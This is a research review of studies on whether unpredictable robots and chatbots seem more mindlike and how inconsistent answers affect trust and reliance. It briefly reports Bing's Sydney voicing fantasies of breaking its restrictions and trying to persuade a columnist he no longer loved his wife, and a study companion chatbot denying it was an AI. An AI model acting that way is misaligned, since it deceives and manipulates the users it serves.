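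The researchers also used the joint Simon task, in which two partners sit side by side and each responds to a different colour. People respond faster when their colour appears on their own side of the screen, and some psychologists take the size of this advantage as a sign of how much a person takes the partner into account. The size of the advantage also did not depend on whether the robot had moved in step. This is weaker evidence of whether people saw a mind in the robot, because the effect does not seem to require a partner with a mind. Heijnen and colleagues cite experiments that found it with a wooden hand and a waving toy cat.

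This result counts only weakly against the gadget studies. The study's Bayes factors compare how well the data fit an explanation with and without an effect. For the two questionnaires, the results were only about 2.0 and 1.7 times as likely if moving in step made no difference as if it did, which is close to inconclusive. The ratio for the money was about 3.9, which is more convincing, but giving money measures generosity, and people may have many reasons for not giving cash to a robot.

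The experiment also varied the robot's predictability for only half of its participants. When the participant led, the robot copied the participant's movements in one session and moved at random in the other. When the robot led, it moved at random in both sessions, and the only change was whether the participant had to copy it. Any effect of unpredictability should therefore appear among the participants who led.

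The averages slightly favor this idea. On the longer questionnaire, which runs from 10 to 70, participants who led gave the robot 28.6 when it moved at random and 26.3 when it copied them. Those who followed gave it 28.2 and 28.0. This contrast between the groups could easily be due to chance. But the 2.3-point gap among those who led is about a quarter of a standard deviation, and Heijnen and colleagues planned the study to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations across the whole sample. They would probably have missed a small effect confined to half the sample.

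The procedure may have weakened the effect further. The experimenters told participants in advance that the robot would avoid copying them, so nobody had to wonder why it moved differently. Participants also spent much of each hour on the joint Simon task, where the robot always took the same time to respond. By the time they answered the questionnaires, they had seen a lot of regular behaviour from a robot that was supposed to seem unpredictable. If both of the original ideas are right, the two effects would also work against each other, because a robot that moves in step with someone is more like a person but easier to predict.

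In another experiment that Heijnen and colleagues cite, the joint Simon effect was larger when experimenters told people that a robot's programming was "biologically inspired" and autonomous than when they called it purely deterministic. This suggests that people's beliefs about the source of a robot's behaviour can matter even when they are not comparing a regular robot with an erratic one.

### Surprises that suggest a motive

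A robot that turns its head at random gives an observer very little to explain, unlike a robot that does something odd that a person might do for a reason. In *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) studied one such behavior, making an offer that is too generous.

In the study, 664 Americans imagined looking for a parking space. An agent calls out and points to a free space, and in half the versions it also offers ten dollars to anyone who parks there. A picture beside the text showed the agent as either the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro or one of five robots, ranging from the machinelike Jibo to the Geminoid, which Ishiguro made and which closely resembles him. Participants decided whether to park, explained in their own words why the agent had made the offer, and then rated the agent.

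The ten dollars raised people's average suspicion from 3.1 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale. They more often thought that the agent had hidden reasons or that something was wrong with the space. Lebrun and colleagues call these imagined drawbacks phantom costs. Suspicion made people less likely to accept, so adding money made the offer less appealing.

The explanations fit the idea that surprising behaviour makes people look for a mind. When a robot offered only the space, participants often explained this mechanically, for instance by saying it was doing its job. When it also offered money, they referred more often to what it wanted, intended or believed. One coder sorted the answers without knowing which version each participant had read, and a second coder who checked about a quarter of them agreed almost perfectly.

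Lebrun and colleagues found no reliable difference among the five robots in how often people explained the offers by mental states. They had expected a robot's looks to matter, because a vending machine that dispenses extra snacks just seems broken, and they thought people might see a machinelike robot the same way. One reason for the similar results may be that every robot greeted the driver and made its offer in a full sentence. A vending machine that offered ten dollars in the same words might also arouse suspicion.

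Although participants explained the generous robots more in terms of a mind, the same participants rated agents that offered money lower on anthropomorphism (3.80 compared with 4.16 out of 7) and intentionality (4.14 compared with 4.44). Both effects are small (0.35 and 0.23 standard deviations).

Most of this contradiction comes from what the scale measures. The overall score is an average that includes how warm and trustworthy the agent seems, and it counts creepiness against the agent. Those two parts account for more than three-quarters of the fall, so the fall mainly reflects dislike of the generous agents. Ratings of how alive and humanlike the agents seemed barely changed. The intentionality score also averages "intentional" with "rational", "intelligent" and "self-reliant", and paying a stranger to take a free parking space is not very rational. According to *The roles of cognitive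 dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, people who attribute goals to a machine also assume that it is rational, predictable and consistent. A robot with an obscure motive could thus seem to want something and still lose points for intentionality.

The parking offer was unexpected rather than erratic, since the robot did one strange thing and participants had no chance to find out whether it would do so again. QBo's random movements were erratic, but none was strange on its own. The offer clearly affected how people explained the robot, while the movements had no clear effect on anything. The two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the contrast is what one would expect if surprising behavior makes people see a mind mainly when it suggests a motive.

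A surprise can also make people suspect that a human is involved. When the offer became too generous, participants' belief that somebody was operating the robot remotely rose more for Nao, a small humanoid, than for Jibo or Sanbot, which look less human. People who believe this attribute the behaviour to the operator's intention without attributing a mind to the robot.

### What else changes with unpredictability

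In October 2003 a tiger attacked the entertainer Roy Horn during a show in Las Vegas. Waytz uses the public reaction as an example of how people explain unexpected events. Many said the tiger had gone crazy, and the comedian Chris Rock replied that it had just behaved like a tiger. The attack was hard to predict, but it was also terrible, unlike anything in his act's nearly 30 years on the Strip, beyond the performers' control, and seemingly aimed at someone. Any of these features might have made people talk about the tiger's state of mind. Experiments on unpredictability have a milder form of the same problem, because it is hard to separate the effect of unpredictability from the effects of other features.

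Error is the most obvious example of unpredictability. Suppose a gadget fails at random at a fixed rate, and its owner has used it long enough to know that rate. The owner's best prediction for each use is whichever outcome is more common.

| Chance of failure | Failures in 100 uses | Correct predictions in 100 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 |
| 10% | 10 | 90 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 90 | 90 |
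| 100% | 100 | 100 |

As the chance of failure rises from zero to a half, the gadget becomes both worse and harder to predict. Above a half, it keeps getting worse but becomes easier to predict. An experiment that compares a reliable gadget with one that sometimes fails covers only the upper part of the table, where the effects of poor performance and unpredictability can't be separated. Comparing a gadget that fails one time in ten with one that fails nine times in ten would be more informative. They are equally predictable, so if people see more mind in the one that usually fails, unpredictability can't be the reason. If effectance is what matters, the gadget that fails half the time should seem to have the most mind and the one that always fails should seem to have very little. Epley's example of the driver who gets angry at a car that won't start suggests that even a gadget that always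 fails may seem to have a mind.

Loss of control is harder to separate from unpredictability, because people can usually predict what they control. They can also predict some things they don't control, such as the time of sunrise. A fair comparison would give people one machine that they can predict but not influence, such as a robot that follows a published timetable, and another that they can stop at any moment but can't predict.

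Lacking control may lead people to see more mind in a machine even when the machine didn't cause the lack of control. The review by Waytz and colleagues cites experiments in which people believed more strongly in a God who plans and controls events after they had thought about times when they lacked control, or had encountered the idea of randomness. Similarly, a participant who feels helpless in the laboratory, for example because the game is hard or the instructions are confusing, might see more mind in the robot.

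Novelty also differs, even when both groups meet the same robot for the same length of time. After ten identical responses a predictable robot has become familiar, while an unpredictable one can still do something new, so people may pay it more attention. The survey about malfunctioning computers is less open to this objection because people were judging machines they already owned, but it can't establish cause and effect. Longer experiments would help. If the predictable and unpredictable robots seemed equally mindful after a month of daily use, novelty would be a likely explanation for the earlier difference, although people might also have learned to predict the robot or stopped caring what it did.

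Finally, unpredictable movement often looks purposeful. Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that Chicago Booth mentions, rolls away so that its owner has to get out of bed to switch it off. Turning at random would make it harder to catch than rolling in a straight line, and would make it look as though it were trying to get away. An observer might see a mind in Clocky because it appears to be escaping, and might not see one in a clock that turned just as randomly in an empty room. By telling participants that QBo would avoid copying them, the experimenters also gave its random movements a purpose, which makes the movements' small effect even more surprising.

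In the remaining one of their five studies, Waytz and Morewedge's team avoided most of these problems by changing how much people wanted to predict a robot, while leaving the robot itself unchanged. All participants watched videos of the robot, but a randomly chosen group was paid for predicting its behaviour. Waytz reports that this group anthropomorphised the robot more. The robot's behaviour did not depend on who was paid, so the result can't be explained by differences in its errors, movements or apparent goals, or by the idea that erratic behaviour seems human.

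This is good evidence that wanting to predict a machine can make people see more mind in it. But payment probably also made participants watch more closely, and close attention alone might make a robot seem more alive. A study could test this by paying another group to count the robot's turns, which requires attention but not prediction. If that group anthropomorphised the robot just as much, attention alone could explain the result. The payment study also doesn't show how often unpredictable machines make people want to predict them outside the laboratory. Mubin and Bartneck's participants had good reason to want to predict their robot, but some just stopped using the command that didn't work.

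## Do chatbots seem more like agents when their answers vary?

The most direct test found no measurable change in how humanlike a chatbot seemed, but the test was too small to be conclusive. Interviews suggest that people interpret a chatbot's surprising behavior in opposite ways, partly depending on how they think it works.

### One answer or ten

Swoopes and colleagues hoped that showing people how a chatbot's replies vary would make it seem less human. They reasoned that only a machine could produce ten replies at once, and that the differences would reveal that it draws each reply from a range of plausible texts. The effectance and free-choice explanations suggest instead that variation should make the chatbot seem more like an agent.

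The 19 participants came from the researchers' university, and most were studying computer science. Each worked on one of four questions throughout: who invented the lightbulb, the puzzle about Keira, Clarissa and Olive, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn and why, or how a senior engineer can best keep a healthy work-life balance. They first answered alone, then again with one GPT-4 reply, with ten replies, and with ten replies in which colours marked similar passages. The researchers asked participants to imagine having put the question to the model on ten separate occasions. After each display, participants filled in questionnaires about anthropomorphism, trust and workload.

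The number of replies had no statistically significant effect on any of the questionnaire scores. Participants' responses varied more in the interviews. Of two participants given the logic puzzle, one rated the replies "very lifelike, so a five, with all these different responses", while the other called the output "word salad". A participant given the work-life question argued that a person asked the same thing ten times would also keep the main point and change the rest.

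Participants also differed on trust. Some took agreement between replies as a sign of reliability. One thought a model giving many different answers had "no idea what it's talking about", but another thought the variety showed how much it knew. If people react in opposite directions, their reactions could cancel out in the average.

### Why the test was too small

Suppose that seeing ten replies instead of one changes people's anthropomorphism scores by 0.3 standard deviations (measured on the differences between each person's two scores). With 19 people, a simple comparison of the two conditions would have only about a 24% chance of detecting this effect. An 80% chance would require about 90 people or, with 19 people, an effect of about 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for a change in how replies are displayed.

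Splitting the participants across four questions makes this worse, because the replies varied in different ways. The Jupiter replies gave the same main answer with different structure and focus, while the puzzle replies contradicted each other. The intentional stance predicts that people will treat these cases differently, but the overall test averages them. Only five people were given the puzzle, so a comparison within that group would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect were at least about 1.7 standard deviations.

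Swoopes and colleagues found some differences between the question groups, with p-values of 0.02 to 0.04. They warn that these may be misleading, since they ran many tests after the overall one had found nothing. The groups had also read about different subjects, so the comparisons can't show the effect of seeing more replies.

The order of the displays may have hidden an effect as well. About half the participants saw both sets of ten replies before the single reply to the same question, so they already knew how much the model's answers varied when they rated the single one. Participants also had a low general tendency to anthropomorphise, as Swoopes and colleagues point out, which left little room for the ratings to fall.

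### Meeting variation over time

Even a much larger version of this experiment would not show how people react to variation in ordinary use. Participants who see ten replies side by side don't have to predict the next one and find out they were wrong. They had up to four minutes to read all ten, an average of 24 seconds each, compared with two minutes for the single reply. The layout also looks like machine output, which was one of the researchers' aims.

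A user who asks a chatbot the same question on different days will notice that the answer changed only if she remembers the first one. She might then think the chatbot changed its mind. She would be less likely to think so if she saw all the answers together.

Some users may not notice that a chatbot's answers vary, and everyday variation can't affect them if they don't notice it. *Beyond Tools* (2025), an interview study of heavy users, found that participants mostly thought of language models as consistent and decisive, and some described the output as "uniform". When these users do find a contradiction, it should surprise them more, and effectance would then predict a stronger reaction.

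### When the output makes no sense

In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) asked 20 people to use ChatGPT 3.5 and experience its "nonsensical hallucinations" (unpredictable, meaningless replies to a request), and interviewed them about it. Participants who had a computer science background or had consistently used language models before saw these replies as errors, while novices saw them as the system acting on its own.

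The replies also abruptly changed how participants saw ChatGPT. It had seemed soothing and polite, but now seemed like either an obscure "alien" or a humanlike being that might be hostile to humanity. Rapp and colleagues report that the change unsettled participants and may have revealed an underlying fear of AI.

The experienced users seem to have stopped treating the chatbot as a rational agent, as Dennett would expect, perhaps because they knew that a text-generating program can produce bad text. Novices had no such explanation, so they still saw an agent but couldn't work out its reasons. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly attribute the problem less to the reply than to the lack of a mental model that can explain it.

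This fits the effectance explanation well, but the study can't show that knowledge caused the difference. The researchers did not assign people to be experts, and computer scientists may simply be more reluctant to say that a program acted by itself. A better test would explain sampling to a random half of a group of novices, then show them all the same nonsense.

The explanation might not make the chatbot seem to have less of a mind overall. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes an experiment in which people watched a short video about language models, or no video, and then judged how much the models had each of 40 mental capacities. People who watched a video presenting the models as companions attributed these capacities to them more strongly. Videos presenting the models as machines or tools changed people's attitudes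 towards them but not beliefs about their mental capacities. A novice might still use the explanation to make sense of an odd reply while keeping the same general view of ChatGPT.

According to *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), users alternate between treating a language model as a tool and treating it as humanlike, depending on the risks they face. An interview right after a strange reply could therefore record a reaction that fades by the next day.

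Strange output doesn't always raise ratings of humanlikeness. Kishnani (2025) had 60 people talk to a chatbot prompted to seem not quite human, one prompted to talk like a human, or an actual human. Participants rated the not-quite-human chatbot lowest on anthropomorphism and animacy (how alive it seemed). This is compatible with the interviews, because a chatbot that seemed like an alien with plans of its own would also score low on humanlikeness.

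The best-known case of unsettling chatbot output is a long conversation in February 2023 between the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney. Fortune (2023) recounts that Sydney described "fantasies" of breaking Microsoft's restrictions and spreading misinformation, and tried to convince Roose that he no longer loved his wife. It could also contradict itself, as in "I am Sydney, but I am not". The episode made many people wonder about machine sentience, but it is weak evidence about the effect of variation alone, because Sydney was also emotional, hostile and preoccupied with itself. People probably would not have asked whether it was conscious if it had only given inconsistent answers to a factual question, such as the date of a battle.

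### A chatbot that got bored

A chatbot that changes the subject surprises users more mildly. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, built an AI companion called "Day" and had 22 adults chat with it for about a month. On average, each participant exchanged 168 messages with Day over nine sessions. Before each session, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated a plan from all the earlier conversations, which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 used in its replies.

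Day had two strategies that participants didn't know about. In one, it explored a subject in depth and kept asking about it even if the participant tried to avoid it. In the other, it changed topics at random and had instructions to "get bored". In one chat, it said it was bored of talking about heavy subjects and asked about life in South Dakota instead.

Participants experienced the sudden changes as Day deliberately taking over the conversation. One woman said Day had "a mind of its own" because ChatGPT just agreed with her when she vented, while Day told her it was more curious about something else.

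However, persistence also made Day seem intentional. Half the participants felt at times that Day had its own agenda, mainly because it kept asking questions. Unpredictability can't easily explain this, since a chatbot that never drops a subject is fairly easy to predict. Both strategies took control away from the user, which might explain the sense of an agenda.

Too much repetition had the opposite effect. Eight participants said that Day felt "fake" when it kept returning to the same topics, and its behavior began to look scripted. A chatbot that repeats the same question appears to be following a routine, but it appears to have a goal if it finds new ways to pursue the subject. The seeking and clockwork carts described earlier differ in a similar way.

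The study can't measure how much the topic changes mattered because Day's strategy depended on the date. Day was persistent until 22 July, changed topics until 22 August and then became persistent again, so differences between the strategies could reflect how long people had known Day. The study also had no version of Day without a strategy. Day was instructed to pose as a human. When a participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being one, although the consent form had disclosed that participants would be talking to an AI.

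Day also gave reasons for changing the subject. A chatbot that says it is bored supplies a motive for the change. Switching from grief to South Dakota without comment might just make it look broken. The study is therefore closer to the parking experiment, in which an odd offer made people look for hidden reasons, than to a test of random variation.

At the end of the study, Yun and colleagues showed participants Day's notes about them and its goals for their conversations. Half then looked more critically at moments when Day had seemed to learn from them. Participants still said that Day "wanted depth" or "decided to move on". These words may be figurative, and 13 of the 22 participants only ever called Day "it". The explanation also described Day's goals, so it gave participants little reason to stop talking about what Day wanted. Learning that a random number had changed a word in Day's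 reply might have more effect.

### Brief exposure

*Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026) reports four experiments that tested whether a short encounter with a chatbot makes people see more mind in it. Some participants read example replies and others chatted with a model. The models included ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude. The researchers' summary for general readers, *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (QOSHE, 2026), reports that exposure increased perceived agency and, in some cases, perceived experience.

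Reading selected examples sometimes had a larger effect than chatting live. The researchers think this is because many people who chatted asked factual questions, as if using a search engine, while the examples showed humour, creativity or unusual reasoning.

These results don't isolate the effect of variability, because people who read a chatbot's replies also encounter fluent language, wide knowledge and jokes. Reinecke and colleagues argue that language alone is a strong sign of an agent. Isolating variability would require showing two groups equally good replies that differ only in how much they vary. Surprise might still play a part, but being surprised by a chatbot's ability is different from being unable to predict its replies. For example, after twenty good jokes, a user is no longer surprised that the chatbot can joke but still can't guess the next one.

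Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects*, found that people also rated their own minds more highly after exposure to language models. The participants had not become less predictable to themselves in those few minutes, so exposure must be able to change ratings of mind by some means other than unpredictability.

In the four experiments, people who had used chatbots more also attributed more mind to them. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Rapp and colleagues' finding that experienced users saw nonsense as an error, because the two studies covered different questions. A frequent user might think a chatbot is good at planning and still recognise a malfunction.

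### Pauses and typing

A chatbot's response time can vary even if its wording stays the same. *Beyond Words* (Zhou and Hu, 2024) cites experiments in which chatbots seemed more humanlike when they waited before replying than when they answered almost instantly. It also cites work in which irregular response times made people more willing to follow a chatbot's advice.

In a preliminary experiment, Zhou and Hu compared three chatbots that used the same model to write replies but displayed the replies differently. The first typed quickly without pausing. The second paused for random lengths of time. The third also paused, but edited its text as it typed, for instance by deleting a word or replacing it with a synonym.

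Participants liked the third chatbot best and described it as "natural", "human-like" and "thoughtful". Many found the fast one "unreal". Their least favorite was the one that only hesitated, which they called "dumb" and "robotic", so random pauses alone did not make the chatbot seem more human. The third chatbot's edits were also random, but they looked like the result of thought because people edit their writing to improve it.

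How an AI character fills a pause also affects how alive it seems. In *Wait for It* (2026), 18 people talked in virtual reality to an AI character that covered its delays in different ways. They rated it as more alive when it made a thinking gesture (4.22 on average) than when it used spoken fillers (3.44) or showed a spinning symbol (3.39). It scored 3.67 when it gave no signal, but the difference from the gesture score narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). One participant said that the gestures made the character "more human-like".

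These studies concern how a chatbot delivers its answers, so they don't establish whether changing the answers themselves has the same effect. They do show that timing can confound an experiment on answers. If a chatbot took longer whenever it changed its conclusion, people might take the delay as a sign that it had reconsidered.

### What a decisive experiment would need

A Czech project has proposed an experiment to test directly whether a chatbot's predictability and its users' loneliness affect how much they anthropomorphise it. The abstract of the conference talk (Stojnšek, 2025, in *Into the Mind of AI*) describes the plan but reports no results.

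A study of whether varied answers make chatbots seem more like agents should measure agency and experience separately. In the doctoral thesis *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, Jacobs found that loneliness predicted how much experience people attributed to language models, but not how much agency, and that the link with experience depended on people's earlier exposure to the models. If predictability affected only agency, a single anthropomorphism score would not show which of the two had changed.

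Accuracy is the hardest thing to hold fixed, because two contradictory answers to a factual question can't both be right. One solution is to keep the number of errors the same but distribute them differently. Suppose participants ask a chatbot 20 factual questions and repeat them a day later. The researchers write three versions of the replies in advance and randomly assign each participant to one.

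| Version | Wording on the second day | Conclusion on the second day | Correct replies out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Identical | Always the same | 32 |
| Reworded | New | Always the same | 32 |
| Contradictory | New | Different for 8 questions | 32 |

The repeated and reworded versions are right both times on 16 questions and wrong both times on 4. The contradictory version is right both times on 12 questions and only once on the other 8, in an order participants can't guess. Comparing the reworded version with the repeated one would show the effect of changing the wording, and comparing it with the contradictory one would show the effect of changing the conclusion.

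Even if all three versions of the chatbot were equally accurate, the contradictory one would also seem less competent. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, while someone who gets the same wrong answer twice may never find out. To prevent this, the researchers would have to mark every reply as right or wrong in all three versions.

The replies should have the same length, tone and timing. Tone matters because phrases such as "I might be wrong", emotional language and personal stories make people attribute more inner life to a chatbot, according to research cited in *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*. The chatbot also shouldn't apologise for its contradictions, because an apology could change people's reactions by itself. When Ammari and colleagues analysed the ChatGPT logs of 36 undergraduates, apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor of increased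 use the following week.

Researchers would also need to check that participants noticed the variation. In *Keeping Users Engaged During Repeated Administration of the Same Questionnaire* (2023), an animated agent repeatedly asked people the same questions, with fixed wording for some and new wording for others. Complaints about repetition were most common with the fixed wording, but some people who got new wording still found the agent's responses repetitive. A simple check would be to ask participants, before each second reply, what they expect the chatbot to conclude. Lew and Walther (2023) similarly ran a pilot study for their experiment on chat agents' response speed to find out what people expected from humans and chatbots.

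Finally, the experiment would need to be much larger than the one with 19 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two versions, it would need about 175 people per version, or 525 across all three versions.

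## Do inconsistent answers reduce trust and overreliance?

In experiments, people rated an AI system as less capable when its answers conflicted, and they accepted fewer wrong answers when the supporting text contradicted itself. Most still accepted those wrong answers, though, and conflict also made people slower to adopt right ones, so lower trust is not an improvement in itself.

### Predictability in theories of trust

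Theories of trust in machines included predictability long before chatbots. In Muir and Moray's (1996) model, which *Revisiting Trust in Machines* re-examines, trust depends on a machine's predictability, its dependability and the user's faith in it. Muir and Moray expected trust to develop in that order. An operator would first learn how the machine behaves, then come to depend on it, and only later have faith in it in new situations. Their results suggested the opposite order, with faith first. That seems plausible for chatbots too, because a new user must decide whether to act on the first answer before knowing how the chatbot usually behaves.

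Muir and Moray's participants supervised a simulated industrial process. Their trust in the automation depended mainly on how competent they thought it was, and any sign of incompetence, even one that had no effect on the overall result, lowered that trust. If chatbot users react the same way, a contradiction about a minor detail could lower their trust even when the chatbot's main answer is right.

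Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, argue that trust guides reliance when a machine is too complex for people to understand fully. They distinguish three grounds for trust: what the machine does, how it works and what its makers intended it for. Predictability and reliability belong to the first. But a user who sees a chatbot change its answer may also infer something about how it works, for instance that it is guessing.

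Lee and See argue that people's trust in a machine should match what it can do, and that they should trust it more on tasks it does well than on tasks it does badly. Someone who trusts every answer equally from a chatbot that is right 70% of the time may have the right amount of trust on average but still can't tell which answers to check. Inconsistency could help them choose if it is more common where the chatbot is wrong.

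### How people react to a machine's errors

People seem to forgive machines less readily than they forgive humans. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had 361 people play a university admissions officer and predict from application data how well real business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. First, some participants saw the model's forecasts for 15 students alongside the actual results, some made their own forecasts and saw how accurate they were, some did both, and some did neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

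The model would have earned them more ($1.78 on average versus $1.38), but people who had seen its results were less likely to choose it. Average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People who had seen only their own results were slightly less confident in themselves than those who had seen none (2.47 versus 2.70), but the difference was not statistically significant.

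Across five such studies, 741 people saw both sets of results. The model had done better for 83% of them, yet the groups that saw both sets were among the least likely to choose it. In two of the studies, the human forecasts of airline passenger numbers were off by nearly twice as much as the model's.

This evidence is more about errors than varying output, because the statistical model was a fixed formula that would have given the same forecast for the same student every time. Participants could also use their own judgement instead, which they were used to trusting. A chatbot user with an unfamiliar question may not have such an alternative.

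One explanation is that people expect too much of algorithms. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites research in which people believed algorithms were nearly perfect and lost trust in them faster after errors, however serious the errors were. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) adds that people may doubt that an algorithm can learn from its mistakes. They might have less of this doubt about a chatbot that apologises and corrects itself, whether or not it has learned anything.

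Later work has qualified the finding. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Chatbot users can edit a reply or ask for a new one. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* also notes that people prefer algorithms to humans in some contexts, and that experts are often more averse to algorithms than other people are.

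Chatbot users report mixed reactions to errors. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible output. Their trust was unchanged in 49% of cases, slightly lower in 20% and much lower in 31%. Only 68% were sure they had seen such an error, so some of those whose trust was unchanged may never have noticed one. About one in nine consciously adjusted their trust to the situation. One of them trusted ChatGPT's information completely if "it's ok to be wrong", but only 70–80% if it had to be correct.

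### Why agreement between answers is evidence

Whether users should trust inconsistent answers less depends on how inconsistency relates to error. Suppose that for half of all questions, a model gives the right answer 90% of the time and one particular wrong answer 10% of the time. For the other half, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. A single answer to a randomly chosen question is then right 60% of the time.

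Now suppose the user asks each question twice, in separate chats. On questions the model usually gets right, both answers are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time. On questions it usually gets wrong, both answers are right 9% of the time and both give the same wrong answer 7% of the time, so they agree 16% of the time. Averaged over all questions, the two answers agree 49% of the time and are both right 45% of the time. When the two answers agree, they are therefore right about 92% of the time (45/49).

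The two draws disagree in the remaining 51% of cases. Each is right in only 15 of those 51, or about 29%, and both are wrong in about 41%. So a user who gets two different answers should check another source instead of choosing the one that sounds better.

Agreement helps partly because it raises the probability that the model knows the answer from 50% to 84%. It also helps when the model doesn't know, because its wrong answers are spread over seven possibilities and rarely match. In that case, agreement raises the chance of a right answer from 30% to 56%.

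This doesn't work if the model repeats the same falsehood every time, perhaps because the falsehood is common in its training text. The last column of the table covers the case where this happens for one question in ten and the rest are split equally between known and unknown, as before.

| What the user sees | Chance of being right, no fixed falsehoods | Chance of being right, 10% fixed falsehoods |
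|---|---|---|
| One answer | 60% | 54% |
| Two answers that agree | 92% | 75% |
| Two that disagree (chance for the first) | 29% | 29% |
| Ten answers that all agree | Almost 100% | 61% |

If a model can have fixed falsehoods, meaning wrong answers it repeats in every draw, perfect agreement becomes a weaker sign of knowledge as the number of draws grows, so ten matching answers are less reassuring than two. A model that gives the right answer in 90% of draws will still give a wrong one at least once in ten draws about 65% of the time, while a fixed falsehood will match all ten times. Disagreement remains just as strong a warning, because fixed falsehoods never produce it.

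The calculation also assumes that the draws are independent. If the user asks again in the same chat, the model's input includes its first answer and any doubt the user has expressed. The model may then repeat its answer because of the earlier text, or change it because of the user's doubt.

### Contradictions within an answer

A user can also notice a contradiction within a single response, if the explanation doesn't fit the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each while thinking aloud. Of ChatGPT's 48 first replies, 34 were right and 13 were wrong. Participants ended up agreeing with 33 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones. In those nine cases their confidence averaged 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than when they agreed with a right reply (5.97).

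Some participants noticed contradictions. One reply stated that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, but also that each city had hosted them twice. In another conversation, ChatGPT dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant checked individual facts over three more rounds and reached the right answer.

Participants then repeated the tasks using follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. Only 3 of 47 answers changed, all from wrong to right. Confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Some participants said they felt more confident because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times, but repetition within one conversation is weak evidence that the answer is right.

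Kim and colleagues followed this with an experiment on 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's replies included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The researchers prepared the replies in advance using ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity, and participants never learned whether an answer was right.

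Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. When answers had no links, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78% and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. People accepted unexplained wrong answers more often than unexplained right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

Of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, three contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one.

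Contradictions seem to have cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation but done little more. When Theta gave a wrong answer, people agreed with it about 73% of the time if it had no explanation and 69.7% of the time if its own explanation contradicted it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The experiment also leaves open whether people reacted to the contradiction or to the information in it. All three contradictory explanations contained facts that pointed to the right answer. In one, Theta answered that skin has a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs. A careful reader could answer correctly by comparing the two numbers, without forming any view of how reliable Theta was. By contrast, a reply that gave two different populations for Brazil, both under half of South America's, would give the reader a reason for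 doubt but no help in finding the answer.

Kim and colleagues also did not assign contradictions at random but used ones that ChatGPT had produced, so the three questions with contradictions may differ from the others in ways unrelated to consistency. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions also make people reject right answers.

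### Several answers side by side

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on right answers in *One vs. Many*. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave their own answer, read one, two or three passages by an AI assistant, and then answered again. Each passage named either the United Kingdom, which was correct, or Germany.

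Participants who read conflicting passages rated the assistant as less capable, by about 0.16 standard deviations. Most of those who commented on the conflict thought the assistant did not understand the information, but others found its reasoning sound. Some wrote that it could "get confused", which treats an inconsistency as a human kind of mistake. (The 19 people who saw ten replies at once in the experiment by Swoopes and colleagues showed no clear change in trust.)

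The researchers also counted how many participants changed their answer to match the one in all or most of the passages.

| Passages shown | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two that agreed | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 |
| Three that agreed | 11 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| Three, split two to one | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

When all the passages gave the same answer, nearly everyone adopted it, even people who had been right at the start. When the passages split, fewer people changed their answer, but the drop was about the same whether the majority was right or wrong. The share who changed fell from 92% with three matching passages to 71% with a split when the majority was right, and from 89% to 69% when it was wrong. The groups are too small to rule out a moderate difference between these drops, but there is no sign that the disagreement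 helped people tell which answer to believe.

Some participants judged an answer by how many passages gave it. One was confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages". Counting would make sense if the passages had been generated independently, but Lee and colleagues had produced one passage for each country and then had ChatGPT paraphrase it, so a second passage naming Germany added no evidence.

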